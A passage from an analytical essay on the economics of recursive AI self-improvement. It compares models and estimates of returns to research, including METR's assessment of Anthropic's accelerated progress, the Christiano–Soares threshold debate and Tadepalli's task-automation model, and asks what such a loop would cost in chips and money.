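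Eth and Davidson illustrate both outcomes with an imaginary project in which AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the AI's efficiency. The project starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. If the hardware costs $100 million a month, the three doublings cost $200 million, $300 million and $450 million.

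If each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the second doubling needs three papers, which take a month and a half and cost $150 million, and the third costs about $112 million. The doublings keep getting shorter, so in theory an unlimited number of them fit into eight months, for $800 million in total. Physical limits would end the process long before that. In this version too, ideas get harder to find and the project doesn't need to add chips.

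### A formula for diminishing returns

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A standard equation from the economics of innovation shows where r comes from:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × E^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency and E is the research effort at a given time. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers who work in parallel speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, the same effort produces about 30% slower growth after efficiency has doubled.

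Each doubling of efficiency therefore divides the growth rate by 2^β. To keep the growth rate constant, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). Each doubling of effort thus supports λ/β doublings of efficiency at that constant rate, so r = λ/β.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, research effort E is proportional to efficiency S, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI copies the chips can run. Replacing E with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S then takes 2^(β−λ), or equivalently 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), times as long as the one before.

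If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.94 times as long as the last when r is 1.2, and about 1.09 times as long when r is 0.8.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | 13 months | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 7.6 years | 5 years | 3.9 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 26 years | 10 years | 6.1 years |

The difference between r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 is very large in the end but hard to see at first. After one year, efficiency has doubled 1.9 times at r = 0.8 and 2.1 times at r = 1.2. Even at 1.2, where the loop sustains its own acceleration, progress takes about four and a half years to become twice as fast. A project with such a loop could still wait years for dramatic results, and it would have to pay for its chips the whole time.

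When r is below 1, the formula also gives the number of chips a project must add to keep efficiency doubling every six months. At r = 0.8, effort has to grow about 2.4-fold for each doubling. Doubled efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much work, so the project needs 19 percent more chips every six months, or 41 percent more every year. At constant chip prices, a bill of $10 billion a year would grow to about $57 billion after five years. At r = 0.5, the number of chips has to quadruple every year, and the same bill would pass $10 trillion after five years. Anthropic's computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year, so a successful company can sustain that rate for a while, though no company could do so for long.

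### Estimates from past research

Nobody can measure r for fully automated researchers yet, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from human research, comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. For algorithms of all kinds, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 percent a year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though they tell readers to be especially wary of this figure.

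They consider image recognition a better guide to modern AI. Epoch AI's median estimate of r for that field is 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for solving planning problems such as delivery scheduling), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing programs learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

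Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures, most of which measure a single kind of efficiency. Combining a more efficient training method with better fine-tuning and faster ways of running the model could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures miss could raise it by about as much again. These adjustments bring their estimate of r to between 1 and 4.

They lower that range to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains all came while computing power was growing. Some of those gains may have come from the extra chips, which allowed more and larger experiments. Researchers may also have found easy improvements at each new scale of computing, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scales to explore.

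In the six-month example, an r of 2 would produce runaway growth in about three years. At 0.5, a thousandfold gain would take 37 years. Eth and Davidson think self-sustaining acceleration is at least decently likely, but their view depends heavily on the upward adjustments, which are mostly judgement. Without those adjustments, halving the 1.4 for image recognition to allow for fixed hardware gives 0.7, which is too low for acceleration to sustain itself.

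Other weaknesses could bias the estimate in either direction. Counting researchers ignores changes in their ability. The image-recognition figure measures the computation needed to train a model, while the number of copies depends on the computation needed to run one. And r must eventually fall to zero, when software is as good as the hardware allows. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit is close, because they expect the first automated researchers to need far more computation for training than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that much better learning methods are possible.

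### Three years of progress in one

A loop with an r below 1 can still produce large gains if it starts fast. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) varied this starting speed in simulations for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Each simulation starts with a company that has just gained 900 times as much research labour, as in Forethought's interviews, and whose computing power never grows. The main assumptions are drawn at random from ranges they chose. Software progress starts at 2 to 32 times its 2020–2024 speed, with a median of 8, and r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Software can become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before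 it reaches its limit, and r falls steadily to zero as it approaches that limit.

In about 60 percent of the simulations, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 20 percent it made at least ten. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, took three years. A year of progress means as much progress as AI recently made in a year, while companies were both adding chips and improving software. Davidson and Houlden assume that better software contributed half of that progress, so the simulated AI has to make six years of software progress to match three years of ordinary progress.

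Much of that comes from the initial jump in speed. If software progress became eight times as fast and never accelerated again, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress. Acceleration may also be brief. If r starts at 1.2 and software can improve ten-billion-fold (about 33 doublings), r drops below 1 after five or six doublings, when software is roughly 50 times as efficient as at the start, and progress slows from there.

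The size of the jump also greatly affects cost. In the six-month example, with r fixed at 1.2, efficiency takes almost nine years to become infinite under the formula. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency had recently been doubling every three months, so an eightfold jump cuts the first doubling to 11 days. With the same r and λ, the process then takes less than seven months. If the chips cost $10 billion a year, the slow version costs about $89 billion and the fast one less than $6 billion.

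The evidence for the jump is weak. Davidson and Houlden rely partly on the guesses from those interviews. They also assume that chips and labour have an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so a shortage of experiments never sets an absolute limit on speed. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite as sceptics, doubt that acceleration from software alone would last beyond a tenfold improvement. On the other hand, a real project would probably keep adding chips, and the simulations leave out any such growth.

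The time each round takes is another constraint. In the basic formula, every small gain speeds up research immediately, but some gains only help after the project has trained a successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study from August 2026, finds that runaway growth towards infinity at a fixed date is impossible unless the time per round rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this. If each round took at least a month, a project spending $10 billion a year on chips would spend at least $830 million per round, however good its researchers became.

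### Multiplying the links

These forecasts start from full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do part of the work. They divide the loop into links and describe each with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. They multiply the elasticities to get the strength of the whole loop.

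For example, suppose 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability adds 0.3 percent to research effort. If 1 percent more effort eventually yields 1 percent more efficiency, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. An initial gain of 1 percent leads to another of 0.6 percent, then one of 0.36 percent, and the effect dies out. For self-sustaining acceleration, the strength has to be above 1:

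returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many AI tests on a single scale. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

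They have almost no direct evidence on how much capability adds to research effort, so they calculate how large the effect would need to be. Each extra point of capability would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The actual effect seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, or 60 percent of what the loop needs.

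Even that is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated, and faster work by people raises total research effort by less than fourfold because research also depends on experiments. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided each line of code was as useful as before. A doubling over 16 points would be about 4.4 percent a point, less than a third of the requirement. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.

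The recent gain per point could be higher than the average, though. If a fourfold gain came entirely from the latest eight points, that would be 19 percent per point, which is above the requirement. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing because better models can take over more of the research. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

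The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose a training method has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computation, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total computation falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the method is only about twice as efficient. Further improvements to the same part can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI should be better at improving things that are easy to test, such as the speed of a program, than at designing new kinds of model.

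Some algorithms may also help only when a project has more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until a project had bought enough chips to use them. Even if the AI researchers were brilliant and cost nothing, the project would still have to pay for larger training runs to benefit from their work.

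In the model, spending AI revenue on more chips can also make progress accelerate when research alone is too weak to do so, but the project then pays for each gain.

### Anthropic's faster year

The best evidence on whether progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They examined Anthropic's internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

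METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

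When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate its recent speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from added compute, and that half continued at its old pace, software progress must have sped up about 2.8-fold to produce the 1.9-fold total.

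METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's employees disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, some thought AI had made progress up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these answers little weight. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. It also found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work on its own.

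Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement about data that it says could support several interpretations, though the redactions don't suggest that its conclusions are wrong.

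Anthropic's public and confidential reports differed slightly. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. A confidential version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than this estimate, but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. This differs trivially from 2, and the two organisations agree more closely than their wording suggests.

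### How far the loop falls short

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, the science fiction author and futurist Ramez Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop of AI helping to improve AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that the loop already exists and expects very rapid progress. But he argues that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down as ideas get harder to find.

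Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, who roughly estimate that the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two. The gap between their estimate and Naam's probably has a lot to do with how much AI has added to research effort. If the model's other two values stay the same, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak means each point of capability adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. Over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, effort would then have risen 1.3- to 1.6-fold, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain for themselves.

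Both figures could be roughly right, because one concerns people's work and the other concerns research as a whole. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for the rest, making people four times as productive multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That would make the loop about five times too weak, at the optimistic end of Naam's range. Epoch AI's estimate of the share of model development costs spent on salaries is close to a third.

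METR's assessment is harder to reconcile with Naam's figures. If AI had raised research effort only 1.6-fold, software progress could be at most 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast if the other half of progress came from growth in computing power. METR considers 1.3 the lowest reasonable speed-up for Anthropic, and its central estimate is about 2. Across all developers, it found a speed-up of 1.4. Naam's estimate is therefore plausible for the industry as a whole, but it looks too low for Anthropic unless the company's test scores exaggerate its progress.

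Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR has since found strong evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, but one doubling of the pace is not a runaway process. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Naam points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and says he could be the next to do so.

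Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without more chips, and METR could not observe what would happen if Anthropic stopped adding them. If Anthropic's computing bill quadrupled over the year while progress became twice as fast, each point on the capability index cost about twice as much as it had a year earlier. Some of that money went on serving customers, and some on higher chip prices. But when the pace of progress was steady, a bill growing at the same rate would have quadrupled the cost of a point every year. AI seems to have slowed the rise in the cost of progress at Anthropic, but has not yet reversed it.

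## Whether there is a threshold, and whether a typical researcher's level is enough

Anthropic's research sped up while people still did much of the work, so some of the feedback loop's benefit comes before AI matches a typical researcher. The claim that the loop becomes cheap at that level depends on two assumptions. The first is that something changes sharply there. The second is that a very large number of typical researchers can do everything AI research requires, including the work that now depends on a few exceptional people.

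### The argument between Soares and Christiano

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reassessed the old idea of recursive self-improvement in a post. He conceded that developers might stumble into very powerful AI before AI did much to improve itself. But he thought the important conclusion still held, that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it far surpassed humans.

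Christiano replied that improving AI is one of many things people already do. If AI became about as good as people in general, it would overtake them at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work. He guessed that AI would surpass people at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before surpassing them at AI research, though he admitted he had made up the range. Within AI research, it would take over some parts while people still contributed to others. Progress would therefore speed up continuously, over years rather than decades.

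He suspected that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, were picturing something like a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom splits fewer than one other on average and grows if each splits more than one. In this picture, early AI can improve only some parts of its design, and the gains soon run out. Then, perhaps because of a single innovation, it can improve enough parts that each gain leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates without people.

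Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would have a special advantage at programming, because humans have no part of the brain adapted to code. Christiano thought this did not fit the systems of 2022, which learned to program in much the same styles and with the same tools as people. AI for programming also did not seem far ahead of AI in other fields.

Soares answered that self-improvement was not the threshold he mainly had in mind. Natural selection had pushed humans past some point that chimpanzees never reached, and people then advanced by means other than evolution. He expected AI to go through similar jumps. An AI with a clean, simple design might reach the point of self-improvement first, but he did not think developers were heading towards such a design. His best guess was that AI would do some self-modification. If it did not, he would conclude that the design was so messy that "the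 returns on that weren't worth the costs".

His colleague Rob Bensinger gave several reasons to expect thresholds. Scientific understanding often comes suddenly, when many pieces fit together, and one discovery can lead to others. Starting a new field is also a bigger change than improving an existing one. Humans never evolved separate abilities for astrophysics, biotechnology and economics, yet they developed all three fields within a few centuries. Bensinger inferred that an AI able to do one science would have what it needed for the rest, so it might cross many thresholds almost at once.

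This history is better evidence that ability can change sharply than that it can do so with little time and few resources. People had brains capable of astrophysics for tens of thousands of years before anyone practiced it, and the sciences then took centuries of work and many instruments to develop.

Christiano predicted that measures of AI's usefulness would follow fairly smooth trends, without odd behaviour near a critical point. He expected AI that automates AI research to do ordinary programming and machine-learning work, often in a rather dumb way, by trying many things and taking small steps under human oversight. Agents at OpenAI now work much as he described, and so did the nine agents that Anthropic assigned to its research problem.

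The doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR found also fits his view, since it came before full automation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the finding is a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. He argues that if extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace, the most pessimistic claims about compute for experiments must be wrong, though a shortage could still appear later. Even this argument overstates the effect of labour a little, because Anthropic was also adding chips the whole time.

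Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. Even if that is right, companies would have reached it through a period of accelerating research. A jump could still come at some higher level of ability, where Soares and Bensinger would look for one.

### A sudden bargain or a rising bill

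Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research, including $1 billion to run AI researchers. If there is a sharp threshold, a model just below it might make research 1.2 times as fast, while a slightly better one that costs the same to run might make it 20 times as fast. The same $10 billion would then buy progress that used to cost at least $200 billion. Chips would still be cheap, because AI labour had not been worth much until then.

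If Christiano is right, AI would make the company's research 2, 4 and then 8 times as fast before making it 20 times as fast. At each stage, AI labour would be worth more to the company, so the company would buy more. Rivals and ordinary customers would do the same, and their demand would push up the price of chips, as Todd expects. By the time AI could make research 20 times as fast, running it might cost the company $50 billion a year. That could still be an excellent investment, but the company would have had to increase its spending at each stage.

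The two views are closer than they look, because steady automation can also produce a late surge. If AI does a share *a* of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual pace, then:

speed of research = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

Research is twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and 100 times as fast at 99 percent. Automating the first 1 percent of the work barely speeds up research, but going from 98 to 99 percent doubles its speed. A company could therefore see modest speedups for years and then a sudden large one, without any jump in what its AI can do. But if people still do 5 percent of the work, research can never be more than 20 times as fast. Much depends on what that last part of the work is and whether a typical researcher could do it.

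### Whether a competent engineer is enough

Vladimir Nesov, a longtime writer on AI risk, thinks self-improvement requires less ability than a good researcher has. He points out that evolution produced human minds without understanding them, and that parents can have a child without being AI researchers. He also cites the "bitter lesson" of AI's history, that general methods with more computation have tended to beat methods that depend on human insight. If so, the least capable AI that could build a superintelligence without help would have the skill of a competent engineer. It would take a reasonably efficient design, make it larger and refine it by trial and error, without needing the conceptual ability of a great mathematician.

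Nesov made this argument after OpenAI released o1, and thought that existing designs might be enough with a few more years of scaling. He was unsure whether scaling alone would make AI capable of original conceptual thought. But an AI that could keep testing changes to AI designs might eventually find whatever was missing.

One reader objected that the bitter lesson shows only that developers can do without understanding many things, and that they may still need to understand others. Another expected some kinds of improvement to come quickly but soon run out, and others to come slowly but last longer, so rapid early gains would be weak evidence of where the process ends.

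Even if Nesov is right, the loop would not be cheap. The engineer makes progress largely by scaling, and Nesov had in mind training systems that draw 1 gigawatt and later 35 gigawatts. Running constantly, a 35-gigawatt system would use about 300 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much electricity as the United Kingdom uses. The AI could start improving itself at a lower level of ability, but that would take much more training compute.

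Ord argued in a July 2026 interview that coding may not be the bottleneck. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems are important, and invent new architectures, and he did not think AI systems had shown these abilities. He compared this to mathematics, where people spent something like half their time on numerical calculation until the twentieth century, and where software has since taken over most of the algebra as well. The profession survived both changes because mathematicians still had to choose good questions and create new theories. Ord does not claim that AI will never do these things, but he thinks people who watch one layer of work being automated tend to assume that no others remain.

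He thinks a lot depends on whether AI progress is mostly hill-climbing (making small changes and keeping whatever helps). If it is, he thinks current methods could lead to explosive growth, possibly very soon. If progress also needs rare ideas, a workforce of engineers could get stuck. His examples are connectionism (the attempt to build intelligence from networks of simple units) and the view of intelligence as a form of compression.

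Both of those ideas are decades old, and companies have made a lot of progress since then by refining what they had. A project might therefore complete several rounds of self-improvement before it needed another idea as big. OpenAI's researchers have since credited Codex with helping to generate key insights for pretraining, though that is still some way from inventing a new approach to AI.

Everyday judgement about which experiments to run matters sooner, because failed tests use up expensive chip time. Suppose one in five of an excellent researcher's ideas works, compared with one in fifty of a typical researcher's, and each test costs $1 million in chip time. Each success then costs an average of $5 million with the excellent researcher and $50 million with the typical one, even if both work for free. More typical researchers would produce more ideas, but each test would still cost $1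 million. A project could have a few excellent people choose which ideas to test, but it could then move only as fast as they could review them.

### First-year students and Alec Radford

Forecasts of millions of researcher-equivalents treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli thinks no number of students would be.

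He therefore builds a model in which AI research consists of many different tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research output AI produces per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do. Doing one task extremely well cannot fully make up for doing another badly, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), is below 1.

The rest of the model is close to the equation that Eth and Davidson use. *A* is the level of AI technology and *R* is total research output:

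growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

efficiency = constant × A^η

As before, λ measures how much parallel effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When technology improves by 1 percent, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ (mu) percent, and AI's output per unit of compute rises by η (eta) percent. The numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

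Tadepalli proves that acceleration sustains itself only if both of these conditions hold:

efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

The efficiency condition requires better AI to raise the amount of AI labour per chip faster than ideas get harder to find. The capability condition requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people do not hold back the rest of the work. This condition is easier to meet when σ is higher, meaning that tasks are easier to substitute for one another.

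The table applies his formula for research output to an imaginary team of 100 people, with σ at his central value of 0.61. On their own, the people produce 100 units of research.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with AI labour equal to 10,000 people | With AI labour equal to 100,000 people | With unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 580 | 590 |
| 90% | 6,800 | 21,000 | 37,000 |
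| 99% | 10,100 | 96,000 | 13 million |

Greater efficiency without greater capability adds little when AI can do only half the tasks. Ten times as much AI labour then raises output by only about 6 percent, because 100 people still have to do the other half. Greater capability also has a limited effect if the amount of AI labour is fixed. With 10,000 people's worth of AI labour, raising the automated share of tasks from 90 to 99 percent increases output by less than half, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. However capable the AI becomes, output cannot exceed the combined labour of the people and the AI, which here is 10,100 people's worth, so a project near that limit has to buy more chips to get more research.

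In the model, the loop doesn't start at any particular level of ability. The share of research tasks left to people shrinks but never reaches zero, yet progress can accelerate without limit if AI both takes over tasks and becomes efficient quickly enough. In this respect the model supports Christiano. An AI at the level of a typical researcher would be one point along the way, and a project could infer little from its arrival alone about whether the next round will be cheaper.

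Tadepalli only partly answers the problem of the students. In his model, doing a single task very well is still equivalent to doing it adequately at low cost. He acknowledges this, but finds it easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. The original objection applies again if one of the tasks is choosing what OpenAI should try after GPT-2.

The model also leaves out experiment compute and training compute, and covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking. A project could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still run short of chips to test its ideas or train a successor.

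### Putting numbers on the two conditions

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that must be above 1. The efficiency return is similar to the r that Eth and Davidson estimate from past growth in efficiency and staff, but it uses the efficiency of running models instead of training them. He combines four estimates to conclude that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, and he puts the growth in staff at leading laboratories at about 2.4-fold. Because efficiency grows only slightly faster than staff, the return is only slightly above 1.

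The capability return is harder to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still done by people. He then counts only 46 percent of the horizon's growth, because the rest came from more training compute, which would be fixed in this kind of loop.

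He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence:

| | Central estimate | Range of 95% of simulations | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

In 49 percent of the simulations, both returns were above 1, so acceleration sustained itself. In another 37 percent, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not become efficient fast enough. The reverse happened in only 7 percent, and AI fell short on both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development.

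Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of simulations, a result he considers more robust than the 49 percent. It implies that a project is more likely to be limited by how many AI researchers its chips can run than by how much of the work those researchers can do. The first limit is a problem of cost, and it would push the project to keep buying hardware.

The uncertainty about efficiency is very large. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of performance would give an efficiency return of about 3, but that figure includes savings from cheaper chips. The return would be about 0.84 if research effort had grown threefold a year instead of 2.4-fold, perhaps because AI was already helping.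 Tadepalli also attributes all past efficiency gains to staff growth, although laboratories were adding experiment compute in the same years. Halving his estimate to allow for this, as Eth and Davidson halved theirs, would bring it to about 0.5.

### What the time horizon measures

The capability estimate treats the time a task takes a person as a measure of how hard it is for AI, which makes the estimate less safe than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this measure on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models passed through the easy range during the years Tadepalli uses,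 part of the growth he measured was easy to achieve and will not repeat.

The growth rate of the time horizons seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, even though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Tadepalli needs only the growth rate, and a 10 percent change in it would move his capability return to roughly 3.1 or 3.8.

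AI may be limited to shorter tasks in real work than tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

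If the benchmarks overstate the horizon by a factor of 33, automation has much further to go, but Tadepalli's conditions are unaffected unless the horizon also grows more slowly than estimated. With his other inputs unchanged, the capability return falls below 1 only if the horizon takes longer than about 15 months to double. OpenAI's agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, which suggests at least one doubling in seven months, though the mix of tasks changed. Naam's comparison is a good reason to expect full automation later than the benchmarks imply, but a weaker reason to think that AI is taking over research too slowly to sustain acceleration.

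Ord's objection is harder for this method to answer, because judgement can be quick. An experienced researcher might need ten minutes to see that an experiment is not worth running. On a scale of task length, that decision would count as easier than a day of routine debugging, though a typical researcher might never get it right. If the last tasks left to people are short ones like this, AI could learn to complete longer tasks and still fail at them.

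### Where AI stands on research tasks

METR has begun to test judgement more directly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its latest evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

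In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI, which is a normal part of METR's research. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's bar must be lower than what its staff would find useful, but the improvement within a year is considerable. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

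The gains are easier to see in engineering work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot was small and covered one task with a clear score, and people worked alongside the AI throughout, but the task is the sort of work that Nesov's competent engineer would do.

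The difference between the two kinds of task probably comes from how developers train models. They can have a model attempt coding and mathematics problems repeatedly because a program can check each answer. Ord points out that an AI could not learn to run a café this way without first running 100,000 unprofitable ones. Choosing a research direction is similar, because testing one choice may take months and a large experiment. If each test required $100,000 of experiments, practice on 100,000 choices would cost $10 billion.

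A project might avoid most of that cost if it can train on records of past experiments, or if judgement improves as a side effect of training on other tasks. The year's progress on evaluation design suggests some improvement of this kind is possible. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to stay hard to establish, so a project may have to commit money to the self-improvement loop before it knows whether its AI researchers can choose their own experiments.

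## Whether smaller projects could run the loop

A leading AI company can put money into the self-improvement loop before it knows how well its AI researchers will choose experiments. A start-up or a university has much less money to risk, but it may not need to build its own AI researcher. It can rent a strong model from the company that made it, run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), or train a smaller model with published methods. Renting and downloading both avoid the cost of building the first model that can do the work.

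### Renting a strong model

A smaller project that rents its AI pays list prices. At those prices, $50 million buys the equivalent of about 55 human researchers for a year, with nothing left for experiments. OpenAI may spend only a fifth as much on computing for the same labour.

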